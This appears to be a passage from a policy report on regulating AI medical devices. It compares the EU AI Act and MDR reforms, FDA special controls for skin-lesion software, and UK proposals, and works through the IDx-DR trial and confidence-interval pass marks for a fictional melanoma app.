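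Article 43(3) also gives notified bodies powers that the MDR does not spell out. They get full access to the training, validation and test data, and if the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy them, they can run their own. As a last resort, they can demand access to the model, including its parameters. An assessor who wondered whether the melanoma software had learned to recognise surgical ink could search the training photographs for ink instead of relying on the company's summary.

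In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, the corresponding group of national representatives under the AI Act, published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6. MDCG 2025-6 treats the two laws as complementary and explains that manufacturers can include the AI Act's tests and documents in those they already prepare for the MDR. This is helpful, but the guidance mostly restates the two laws and offers little on harder practical questions, such as how to treat changes to software already on sale.

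The single procedure still has to cover two sets of requirements. Article 9 of the AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, which goes beyond the definition of harm in ISO 14971. If the melanoma software worked equally well for everyone but its rejection messages were available only in German, the company might have nothing to enter in its ISO 14971 file but still have to consider the language barrier under Article 9. Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, found that researchers often complained about such mismatches, particularly in risk management and in surveillance after sale, and that there was uncertainty about how the AI Act applies to software that hospitals build for their own patients.

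### Standards that are still missing

Articles 9 to 15 are far more specific than the 2019 guidelines, but they set no thresholds for compliance. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU usually has technical committees fill in such details through harmonised standards, and a manufacturer who follows those standards is presumed to meet the law.

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write these standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began in October 2025.

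Semedo and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no harmonised standards existed for AI medical devices. The studies they reviewed end in 2025, but legislators gave a similar reason in May 2026 for postponing the high-risk duties. According to Taylor Wessing, the legislators acknowledged that the standards, guidance and conformity assessment arrangements were not ready.

Manufacturers have other AI standards to work with. In 2023, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk. ISO's guide to risk management for machine-learning devices followed in June 2026. The melanoma company could learn a good deal from all three, but none of them gives it the presumption under the AI Act. The first two apply to any industry, and even an exemplary management system doesn't guarantee that a company's software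 will detect melanomas.

Semedo and colleagues found the gaps most noticeable in risk management, cybersecurity, clinical evidence, data quality, bias, explainability and the management of changes. They add that most MDCG guidance never mentions AI and that some companies use the FDA's guidance to help them through the European procedure. Even a complete set of standards would probably leave the hardest choice to the manufacturer, because a committee writing for all medical AI is more likely to prescribe how to measure sensitivity than to decide how many melanomas a product may miss.

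### The proposal of December 2025

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The legislators who wrote the Act put medical devices in Section A, with toys and lifts. The requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products in this section. Section B contains cars, aircraft, ships and other products that had elaborate approval systems of their own. An AI system in a Section B product can still be high-risk, but almost none of the Act applies to it. The legislators left the high-risk requirements to be added through later rules for each sector.

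On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B, in Article 4 of COM(2025) 1023. The same device reform would also end the five-year recertification cycle. The summary table in the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) covers the move in one sentence. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the law firm Hogan Lovells called the move "a disruptive shift".

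In place of the AI Act's requirements, the Commission would get the power to add requirements to Annex I of the MDR by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block but not amend. When using this power for high-risk AI, the Commission would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements but would not have to copy them. The clause sets no date by which the Commission must act.

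Two other parts of the reform affect AI. The first would change the classification rules to lower the class of some devices, including software. According to TMF (2026), a German association for medical research networks, the Commission intends more software to fall into a lower class under Rule 11. This could change how the AI Act applies even if the Section B clause failed. A product that dropped to class I and no longer needed a notified body would not meet the second condition of Article 6(1), so it would stop being a high-risk system.

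The second would reduce what notified bodies examine. For classes IIa and IIb, they would assess the technical file of one representative device, which could stand for a group of similar devices, a category or the manufacturer's entire portfolio. They would audit the manufacturer only every two years if there were no safety concerns. If the melanoma company also sold a program for rashes and another for burns, the notified body might examine the file for rashes but never the one for melanoma. Because the AI Act's checks are part of the same assessment, notified bodies could examine fewer AI systems even if devices stayed in Section A.

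The Commission's evaluation of the MDR and IVDR found that they had made devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost. It also found that procedures were slow and that notified bodies applied the rules differently. The Commission expects simplifying the rules to save 3.3 billion euros a year, including 2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). It also reported broad support in its consultation, but companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions, and one came from a consumer organisation.

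The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that its targeted simplifications had no viable alternatives. That is a weak justification for the Section B clause. The obvious alternative was to leave devices where they were and remove the duplicate duties one by one, as legislators agreed to do five months later.

### The Digital Omnibus keeps devices in Section A

A second bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was already under way. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 to amend the AI Act, mainly by delaying the high-risk duties until standards and guidance were available. Industry associations saw it as a chance to get devices out of Section A sooner. According to the campaign group Health Action International, two committees in Parliament drafted amendments that would have deleted Section A and moved its contents to Section B.

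Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Members voted on the whole package, including the move to Section B, so the margin doesn't show how many of them cared about medical devices.

Parliament did not get its way on devices. In the agreement that it reached with the member states on 7 May 2026, medical devices stay in Section A. Taylor Wessing lists what the industry got in return:

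- The duties for AI in medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. This is a fixed date, whereas the Commission had wanted one that depended on the standards being ready.
- The Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where the MDR or IVDR already imposes equivalent ones.
- The definition of a safety component is narrower, which is why the skin camera's lamp program escapes.

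*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties begin become subject to them only if their design changes significantly. The melanoma company could therefore sell its current version in 2027 and avoid Articles 9 to 15 as long as it made no significant design changes. This gives companies a reason to avoid such changes even when they would improve the software.

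The omnibus did not settle the Section B clause, which was in the device reform bill. The two approaches start from opposite defaults, though they could eventually lead to similar rules. Under the omnibus, a duty in the AI Act applies to devices unless the Commission finds that it duplicates one in the MDR, whereas under the device reform it would apply only if the Commission added it to the MDR. A busy or divided Commission might do neither, in which case the melanoma company's duties would depend on the default.

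### What Section B would change in practice

Most of the melanoma company's work would stay the same. It would still need a risk analysis, a clinical evaluation, instructions, a quality management system and a notified body. It would no longer have explicit duties to examine its training data for bias, build in automatic logs or design the software so that a doctor can oversee it. The notified body would lose its explicit right to access the data and the model.

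The general practitioners would notice a bigger change, because the AI Act also imposes duties on "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use a system. The MDR has no concept of a deployer. Under Article 26, a practice that used the melanoma software would have to assign someone competent to oversee it, control the quality of the photographs as far as it could, and monitor the software in use. The German Medical Association (2026) warns that without these duties nobody's responsibilities would be defined, leaving a gap in the protection of patients and users. It particularly stresses human oversight, which it says doctors cannot delegate, least of all to AI.

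The association represents doctors, many of whom would have to carry out these duties, so its request to keep them deserves some weight. It would prefer to drop the Section B clause or to write the AI Act's requirements, including Article 26, into the MDR itself. If the clause stays, the association wants the Commission to be required to "include" the requirements in its delegated acts, not merely take them into account. It also wants the move to wait until the new rules are in force, so that there is no period when neither set applies. Such a gap could not open before August 2028, when the AI Act's duties start, so the Commission has some time to write replacements if it wants to.

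### Duplicated duties or lost safeguards

MedTech Europe, which in 2019 thought that device law already did most of what the guidelines ask, now says much the same about the AI Act. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* uses as its main example a company that develops software to help pathologists detect cancer. Under the MDR, the company must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate pathway for the AI component would repeat all this "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". It also argues that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device, so one law should deal with both, and that moving to Section B would not reduce oversight.

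Article 43(3) of the AI Act already puts both laws into one assessment, which weakens the example. The Act does add something, though. An assessor with access to the pathology company's training data could find out whether all the slides came from two hospitals, which might well matter to patients at a third.

The industry's argument about cost is stronger. Two laws with different definitions mean more documents, more interpretation and more disagreements with assessors, and there are no harmonised standards to settle them. MedTech Europe (2026) complains of slow and unpredictable assessments under the MDR alone and reports that companies are already redirecting investment away from Europe. An extra layer of rules would burden small companies most, and the Commission estimates that small and medium-sized firms make up around 90% of the sector. The German association BVMed sees the reform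 as a way to keep the useful AI requirements, by adding them to Annex I of the MDR, while clarifying which law takes precedence.

Critics answer that the industry is asking legislators to give up existing duties for replacements that may never be written. Health Action International argues that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. This fairly describes how Section B works. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that devices were about to leave the AI Act alongside the device reform. The association represents Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies that earn money from assessments, so it has a commercial interest in more assessments.

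The outcome may also matter less to developers than either side suggests. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, published a questionnaire on AI in medical devices in 2024, years before the AI Act's duties for devices were due to start. Assessors who use it ask, under the MDR, how the manufacturer collected and labelled its data and how it trained and tested the model. A developer who can answer those questions has already done much of the work for Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. But the questionnaire is not law, so a manufacturer can dispute whether the MDR entitles the assessor to an answer, and some notified bodies may press for one harder than others. The argument also doesn't extend to the duties of deployers, whom notified bodies do not assess.

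Semedo and colleagues selected 70 studies, published between 2018 and 2025, from 4,110 database records and extracted 261 challenges and 113 recommendations. They sorted these into five areas: the regulatory framework, data, accountability and ethics, development and deployment, and certification. Researchers raised problems with the regulatory framework in 62 of the 70 studies, more than in any other area. Most of them considered AI devices heavily regulated, though some saw too little regulation of synthetic data and of AI companies' access to clinical information. Transparency was the only subtopic with more recommendations than challenges.

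These numbers support the industry's claim that the two laws fit together badly. They do not show that devices should be removed from the AI Act, because the reviewers counted how often researchers raised a problem, not how much harm or expense it caused. Almost nine in ten of the studies had an author at a university, so the results mostly reflect what academics noticed. The high-risk duties have not yet applied to any device, so all descriptions of the burden of complying with both laws are forecasts.

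On balance, the critics have the better argument about which step should come first. If the AI Act's requirements are mostly duplicates, the Commission can use its new power under the omnibus to remove them one at a time and explain each removal. If it removes them all first and decides later which to restore, patients bear the risk of any delay.

### The vote of 3 December 2026

Parliament's public health committee leads on the device reform, and the German conservative Oliver Schenk steers the bill as rapporteur, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The committee voted on 3 December 2026 and seems to have kept the Section B clause in some form. RAPS describes the committee's version as largely retaining the Commission's proposal. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband criticised the committee for missing a chance to improve patient safety and warned of fewer independent checks and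 of exemptions from the AI Act. This warning suggests that the committee kept the main exemption. Parliament had also backed the move to Section B in March. It is less clear whether the committee tightened the conditions, for example by requiring the Commission to adopt AI rules by a certain date, as critics of the clause would like.

The vote does not change the law. The full Parliament can still amend the committee's text, and then Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to agree on the same wording. Parliament gave up the move to Section B in its negotiations with the Council in May, and it may have to do so again. If the clause becomes law before August 2028, the high-risk duties will be removed for medical devices before they take effect.

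The melanoma company has to prepare before it knows whether the clause will pass, because collecting and labelling new photographs takes longer than amending a technical file. Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to build the AI Act's requirements into their existing quality management and MDR documentation instead of creating a parallel system. If the company prepares and the clause passes, it will have kept some logs and written some explanations that no law required. But if the clause fails and the company has no record of where its training photographs came from, it may have to reconstruct that record years later or train the software again.

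## United States and United Kingdom: guidance, device-specific rules and review

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general AI law like the AI Act. If the melanoma company sold its software in either country, it would still face requirements on accuracy, bias and human oversight, but under device law. Some of the American requirements are more precise than anything in the AI Act. For example, an FDA regulation on one type of skin-lesion software has included a minimum sensitivity since April 2026.

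### General controls and quality systems

The most basic American requirements, called general controls, apply to nearly all devices. The manufacturer must register with the FDA, list its products, label them truthfully, report deaths and serious injuries, and run a quality system. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality-system rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies. The melanoma company could therefore use largely the same procedures on both sides of the Atlantic.

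General controls contain nothing specific to AI, but a company that follows them will have records of how it designed and tested its model. A regulator's software specialist, interviewed in *Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024), defended this indirect approach, saying that most of a product's risks come from "the design journey it has taken". That is plausible for blurred photographs, which a careful team would anticipate, but less convincing for a model that has learned to recognise surgical ink, which a team can miss even if it follows every procedure.

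Class I devices need only general controls. For class II, the FDA can add special controls, which it writes for one type of device. A new device with no predicate is automatically placed in class III, regardless of its risk, and a successful De Novo request moves it to class I or II. The FDA then writes a regulation for the new type, and any special controls in it apply to every later device of that type, including competitors' devices.

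### A real product for general practitioners

DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists, closely resembles the fictional melanoma software. It shines light on a lesion, analyses the scattered light with a machine-learning model and displays either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". The FDA granted its De Novo request on 12 January 2024, according to the agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reposts as *DEN230008*.

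In the main study, of 1,579 lesions from 1,005 people, the device flagged 95.5% of the high-risk lesions, which were mostly skin cancers. Primary care physicians caught 83.0% of them. The device's specificity was only 20.7%, so it flagged almost four in five of the harmless lesions. All the lesions had already aroused suspicion, however, and the study's analysts estimated that doctors would have had a specificity of 9.0% if they had matched the device's sensitivity. The FDA accepted the extra referrals because it thought the benefit of finding more cancers outweighed them. In Europe, a manufacturer and its notified body would have made that judgement, probably in private.

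### Special controls for skin-lesion software

In March 2026 the FDA published special controls for similar products used by dermatologists. Its order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), moved two existing devices, MelaFind and Nevisense, from class III to class II. These special controls come from a reclassification rather than a De Novo decision, but they bind later devices in the same way. The table matches the main controls to the EU expert group's 2019 requirements.

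| Special control, in the words of the order | What the manufacturer has to do | Requirement of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "at least 90% sensitivity of the device output" | Reach this figure for lesions with high metastatic potential (those likely to spread), or justify a lower one on clinical grounds | Technical robustness and safety |
| "repeatability and reproducibility of device performance" | Show that results hold across operators and in difficult conditions | Technical robustness and safety |
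| "superior accuracy of device-aided users' diagnostic characterization" | Show that doctors do better with the device than without it | Human agency and oversight |
| "not intended for use as a standalone diagnostic" | Print this on the labelling | Human agency and oversight |
| "subgroup analysis by relevant risk factors" | Report accuracy by age, body site, skin type and other factors | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
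| "support the determination of ground truth" | Justify the method of establishing the true diagnoses | Privacy and data governance (data quality only) |
| "subpopulations for which the device may not perform as expected" | Name these patients in the labelling and describe the people in the training data | Transparency |
| "timely periodic updates to FDA" | Monitor the device after sale under a protocol the FDA accepts, unless the agency waives this | Accountability |

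Nothing on the list corresponds to societal and environmental well-being, redress or patients' control over their data. The remaining controls cover matters such as electrical safety, sterility and software hazards.

The FDA added the 90% figure after an advisory panel warned about missed cancers. It set no minimum for specificity, but the manufacturer has to justify the figure it reports. The FDA didn't specify in the order whether the whole confidence interval has to be above 90%, which could matter a great deal when there are few melanomas.

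DermaSensor falls under a separate regulation, but its results show how much the detection rate depends on which lesions and patients are counted. The device flagged 24 of 29 melanomas, or 82.8%. If severely atypical moles are included, it flagged 42 of 48, or 87.5%. Among patients aged 40 and over, for whom the device is intended, it flagged 37 of 41, or 90.2%. A manufacturer with these results could therefore pass or fail a 90% threshold depending on which figure it used. Even the highest figure has a confidence interval from about 77% to 97%, which would have failed the rule the melanoma company set for its own test of bad photographs.

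### Finding a predicate for the melanoma software

DermaSensor's authorisation gives the melanoma company a possible predicate. Under the FDA's entry for this device type, later products are class II and go through the 510(k) route. The company's reviewers would first compare the intended uses. Both products are for doctors without specialist training, but DermaSensor is only for patients aged 40 and over with lesions a doctor already finds suspicious. The melanoma software accepts any adult with a mole that worries the patient or the doctor. If only the patient is worried, the FDA might consider the examination screening, which DermaSensor's indications exclude. The company could restrict its claims to suspicious lesions in older patients, or collect evidence for the wider use and probably file a De Novo request.

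The reviewers would then ask whether the difference in technology raises new questions of safety or effectiveness. DermaSensor touches the skin with a probe that has its own lamp, whereas the melanoma software depends on the light in the surgery and the doctor's phone. The company would argue that poor photographs raise the familiar question of whether the input is good enough, but a sceptical reviewer could reply that DermaSensor's probe never raised that question because it has its own light source.

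Equivalence would be harder to establish for software that keeps learning in use. MelaFind and Nevisense both have fixed algorithms, and the FDA wrote that any other kind of algorithm would "very likely" raise different questions, which would rule out equivalence. If the company itself retrains a cleared model, a large enough change needs a new 510(k), unless the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan that covers it.

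### Does equivalence carry old gaps forward?

Critics of the 510(k) route object that if the FDA let one device onto the market with little data, the next has only to resemble it, and after several such comparisons there may be no good evidence for any of them. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that the route was generally not designed to establish safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

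The dispute came up again with the skin-lesion order. In July 2022 the FDA asked its advisory panel whether enough was known about the two existing devices to write special controls for all later ones. Most members thought not and wanted to know more about how the devices performed in real-world use. Several opposed the change of class altogether. The agency went ahead with the change, replying that it had MelaFind's approval file, published studies, and reports of incidents and recalls, and that the statute allows it to write special controls from the data on a single device.

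This is legally correct, but the panel was worried about the evidence, not the FDA's authority. The special controls address that worry better. They require a new device to make doctors more accurate than they are unaided, and its maker must show this with clinical data. A poor predicate therefore can't lower the standard for its successors, because they are measured against unaided doctors as well as the predicate. A control like this for every device type would answer much of the criticism.

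Evidence about particular patients can still have gaps. DermaSensor's main study included only 12 melanomas in people with the three darkest of six standard skin types, and the device flagged 10 of them. A competitor could test its product on equally few and truthfully say that melanoma is rare in these patients. The FDA tries to fill such gaps by requiring more data after sale. The Hospitalist reported that the agency required DermaSensor's maker to do further testing in groups with few melanomas in the original studies. This seems a reasonable compromise if the company finds enough patients and the FDA insists on the results. Until then, doctors are using a device whose accuracy in these patients is largely unknown.

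The reply also depends on special controls that require clinical data, and some device types have no such controls. Without them, a manufacturer may need little more than laboratory tests and a resemblance to an older product, so the objection still applies. Reclassification also reduces oversight. Makers of skin-lesion devices no longer have to send the FDA a full description of their manufacturing or file the annual reports required under premarket approval, which often also involves a factory inspection. The FDA judged these requirements unnecessary for software that only adds to a trained doctor's judgement.

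### Good Machine Learning Practice and the draft guidance

Special controls each cover one type of device, so manufacturers have to rely on non-binding documents for advice that applies to all AI-enabled devices. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten guiding principles of Good Machine Learning Practice. Under these principles, developers should involve people with different kinds of expertise throughout a product's life, use sound software engineering and security, and fit the model to the available data and the intended use. The patients in the data should represent those the device is for, the test data should be independent of the training data, and the reference diagnoses should come from the best available methods. Testing should take place in clinically relevant conditions and measure how well the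 doctor and the software perform together. Users should get clear information, and developers should monitor the model in use and manage the risks of retraining it.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025, also with ten principles. The most visible change is at the beginning, where developers now have to understand the device's intended use as well as assemble the right experts. This is sensible, since developers can't choose representative patients without knowing whom the device is for.

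These principles are more specific about products than the ethics guidelines are. The melanoma company can infer from "representative of the intended patient population" that it should compare the patients in its photographs with the patients in general practices, which it could not infer from "fairness" alone. But the principles give no figure for how close the match should be, so a company with 30 photographs of dark skin could argue that 30 is enough.

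The FDA came closer to setting out a procedure in January 2025 with a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the 67-page draft covers the user interface, risks and data throughout the product's life, with examples of the documents a company might submit. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that it covers both the content of an application and the design, deployment and maintenance of the device. The draft would mainly help the melanoma company anticipate a reviewer's questions about where the photographs came from, how the company kept the test set separate, how accuracy varies between groups of patients and how anyone would notice if accuracy fell after sale.

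As of late 2026, the guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents it will publish if resources permit. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told a conference that the centre still planned to issue the final version.

Even a final version would have limited force. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Before a device is sold, guidance may still influence a company's behaviour almost as much as law does, because ignoring it risks questions and delay during review. Once the device is on the market, guidance gives the FDA much less to enforce than a special control does.

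### Device rules in the United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the MDR applied. Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Under the 2002 regulations, the manufacturer of a device above the lowest class applies to an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, and puts the UKCA mark on the product. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so the melanoma company could sell there with its European certificate.

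McGarry and colleagues describe the MHRA's role as interpreting the rules, issuing guidance, handling reports of adverse events and prosecuting companies that break the law. Because approved bodies do the assessments, the agency can concentrate on devices already in use. The researchers add that this system can bring in outside expertise on AI, whereas a regulator that does its own reviews has to compete with industry to hire experts.

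The 2002 regulations were not written with AI in mind. They have no counterpart to the MDR's Rule 11, so some diagnostic software can fall into class I, which lets the manufacturer certify it alone. The regulator's specialist told McGarry and colleagues that the classification rules hardly deal with automation beyond distinguishing devices that inform treatment from those that drive it. The specialist also said that software develops faster than regulators can approve changes. The researchers interviewed only four people, but later official proposals addressed both complaints.

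The MHRA started a test programme, the AI Airlock, in 2024 to look for solutions. Developers bring real products that are hard to fit into the existing rules, and work out with the regulator and health service partners what evidence would show that the products are safe. Taking part does not authorise a product, which still needs its conformity assessment. Phase 3 opened for applications in October 2026 and concentrates on surveillance after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The melanoma company might use it to test whether a practice could detect a fall in sensitivity, which is difficult because doctors rarely learn promptly about the melanomas they missed.

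### The National Commission's recommendations

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner. The MHRA published the commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September 2026. It makes 44 recommendations, grouped under proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, said that more than 12,000 patients, clinicians and members of the public contributed.

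The commission's central conclusion is that regulation should become more "proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide", according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026). Regulators would rely less on a single assessment before sale and more on evidence from use. The first recommendation concerns which AI products count as devices and what class they belong in. The commission also proposed staged authorisation, in which a promising product would enter use early under close supervision and gain wider permission as evidence accumulated. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to the plates that learner drivers display in Britain.

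For the melanoma software, that might mean a year of use in a few dozen practices, with a dermatologist checking a sample of the lesions it did not flag. This could produce better evidence than a study on stored photographs. But patients in those practices would be using a product with less evidence behind it than the current rules require, so the value of the idea depends heavily on the supervision.

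The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but its commitments vary in firmness. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI-enabled devices, and a consultation in 2027 on how to qualify and classify these devices. The government has promised only to explore staged authorisation.

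The differences partly reflect what the law allows. The MHRA can run the Airlock and publish guidance under its existing powers. New classification rules would need legislation because the classes are part of the 2002 regulations, though ministers can amend these by statutory instrument without a new Act of Parliament. Opening staged authorisation to products in general would probably need legislation too, because a device without the mark required for general sale can currently be supplied only for clinical investigations or under narrow exemptions. The recommendations that would change most for the melanoma company are therefore likely to take the longest.

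### The three systems compared

| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom (Great Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is binding | The MDR, plus the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028 unless the device reform removes them | The device statute, general controls, and special controls for the particular device type | The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 |
| Who checks | A notified body that the manufacturer chooses and pays | Mostly the FDA's own reviewers | An approved body, or a notified body for CE-marked devices; the manufacturer alone in class I |
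| What is published | Registration and certificate data; a summary of clinical evidence for class III devices and implants | A decision summary for De Novo devices, and usually a shorter one for 510(k) devices | Basic registration data |

The EU is the only one of the three with a general AI law, but only American law sets a minimum sensitivity for skin-lesion software. A law that covers both recruitment software and pathology tools can hardly require more than "appropriate" accuracy, whereas the FDA was writing about one type of product and could set a specific figure. However, the FDA's device-specific rules leave coverage uneven. A company with a new kind of AI device has no special controls to follow until the FDA writes them, while the AI Act would apply to that company from the start, provided it continues to cover devices.

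The three systems also differ in what outsiders can learn. Anyone can read that DermaSensor flagged 24 of 29 melanomas and decide whether that is good enough. If the melanoma software were in class IIb in the EU, the notified body might see equally detailed results, but neither it nor the manufacturer would have to publish them. A British practice that bought the software relying on its CE mark would have to ask the company for the figures.

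## Safety, accuracy and robustness: tests before sale and monitoring afterwards

Neither the 2019 guidelines nor the AI Act limits how often a product may be wrong, so makers of diagnostic software usually run a clinical study and set its pass mark before anyone sees the results. A well-documented early example is the trial of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

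### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The company wanted to sell the software to practices without an eye specialist, so the pictures were taken by staff who had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training. If the software rejected three attempts because the image quality was too poor, staff dilated the patient's pupils and tried again.

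A certified photographer then took more detailed images of the same eyes with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these images without knowing the software's results, and the study treated their majority vote as the true diagnosis. Patients counted as diseased if they had swelling at the centre of the retina or more than mild retinopathy.

IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company. To guard against interference, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and blocked the company's access to the images and results until the trial ended. IDx therefore could not adjust the software's threshold partway through or drop unfavourable cases.

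| | Value the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The researchers wrote that the system exceeded its 85% target for sensitivity. The measured value did, but its confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The formal test only required them to show that sensitivity was above 75%, which they did comfortably.

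In raw numbers, the software flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease and correctly cleared 556 of 621 without it. The table's figures differ slightly because they come from a statistical model, which also corrects specificity for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

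The company also tested whether the result depended on who took the photographs. According to the FDA's decision summary, reposted as Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of them, the software gave the same result every time, excluding five sets of photographs that it rejected. Both cameras were the same model, and the FDA authorised the software for that model only.

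### What the trial did not show

The accuracy figures leave out 73 of the 892 patients who completed the study. The software couldn't produce a result for 33 of them, and 40 had no expert grade. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%. However, almost half of the 73 had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the patients in the analysis. The published sensitivity therefore applies mainly to people whose eyes are easy to photograph. The FDA dealt with this through labelling instructions for doctors to retest or refer any patient for whom the software gives no result.

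In the study, 24% of patients had the disease and 73% of flags were correct. The share of correct flags would also be lower where the disease is less common. In a practice where 10% of patients have it, about half of the flags would be false alarms.

The researchers also did not follow patients to find out whether fewer of them lost their sight. The title of a recent paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, suggests that such follow-up is rare for AI-enabled devices. The lack of follow-up is tolerable for retinopathy, because doctors already have good evidence that early detection and treatment save sight. It would matter more for a disease where early detection has no proven benefit.

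The most useful number in the paper for anyone designing a test may come from an earlier laboratory study, in which an almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues give several reasons why sensitivity was ten percentage points lower in the trial. In the laboratory, the experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed, so they could not find disease that the photographs didn't show. In the trial, the experts had better images than the software did, and novices took the software's pictures. The laboratory result wasn't false, but a doctor who relied on it would have expected the software to miss 3 in every 100 patients with the disease, when in the trial it missed about 13.

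### A pass mark for the melanoma software

The company behind the fictional melanoma software requires the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 85%, which is a stricter rule than IDx set itself. IDx-DR would have failed it, because it detected 173 of 198 diseased patients and would have needed to detect 179.

Such rules are used in practice. According to Innolitics, AEYE-DS, a retinopathy product that the FDA cleared in 2022, had pass marks of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. Its maker seems to have applied them to the lower confidence limits. In a study of 531 people, the product's sensitivity was 93.0% and its specificity was 91.4% with two photographs of each eye.

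To calculate the interval, the melanoma company uses a formula that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *n* is the number of melanomas in the study, *p* is the share that the software found, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is common in textbooks but is unreliable when *p* is close to 1. If the software found 20 of 20 melanomas, the simpler formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Wilson's formula gives a lower limit of about 84%.

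Suppose the software finds 180 of 200 melanomas. Then *p* is 0.9, and the limits are (0.9096 ± 0.0427) ÷ 1.0192, or about 85.1% and 93.4%, so the product passes. If the software had found 90 of 100, *p* would be the same, but the limits would be (0.9192 ± 0.0619) ÷ 1.0384, or about 82.6% and 94.5%, and the product would fail.

With 200 melanomas, the company passes by a single case, since finding 179 would give a lower limit of 84.5%. It is also fairly lucky, because software with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has only about a 56% chance of finding at least 180. With 400 melanomas, the same software would have about an 86% chance of finding the 354 needed to pass. But if 2% of the lesions in general practice are melanomas, the company would have to collect photographs of about 20,000 lesions to get 400. It could save time by adding cases from hospitals, much as IDx recruited patients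 at higher risk. However, a melanoma that has reached a specialist may be more obvious than one that a general practitioner has yet to notice, so hospital cases could make the software look better than it is.

The company should also decide in advance how to treat missing results. Suppose the software rejected every photograph of ten more melanomas. The product passes if the company leaves them out, but if it counts them as misses, the software found 180 of 210, the lower limit is about 80.3%, and the product fails. Either choice may be defensible, depending on what doctors do after a rejection, but a company that chooses after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that lets the product pass.

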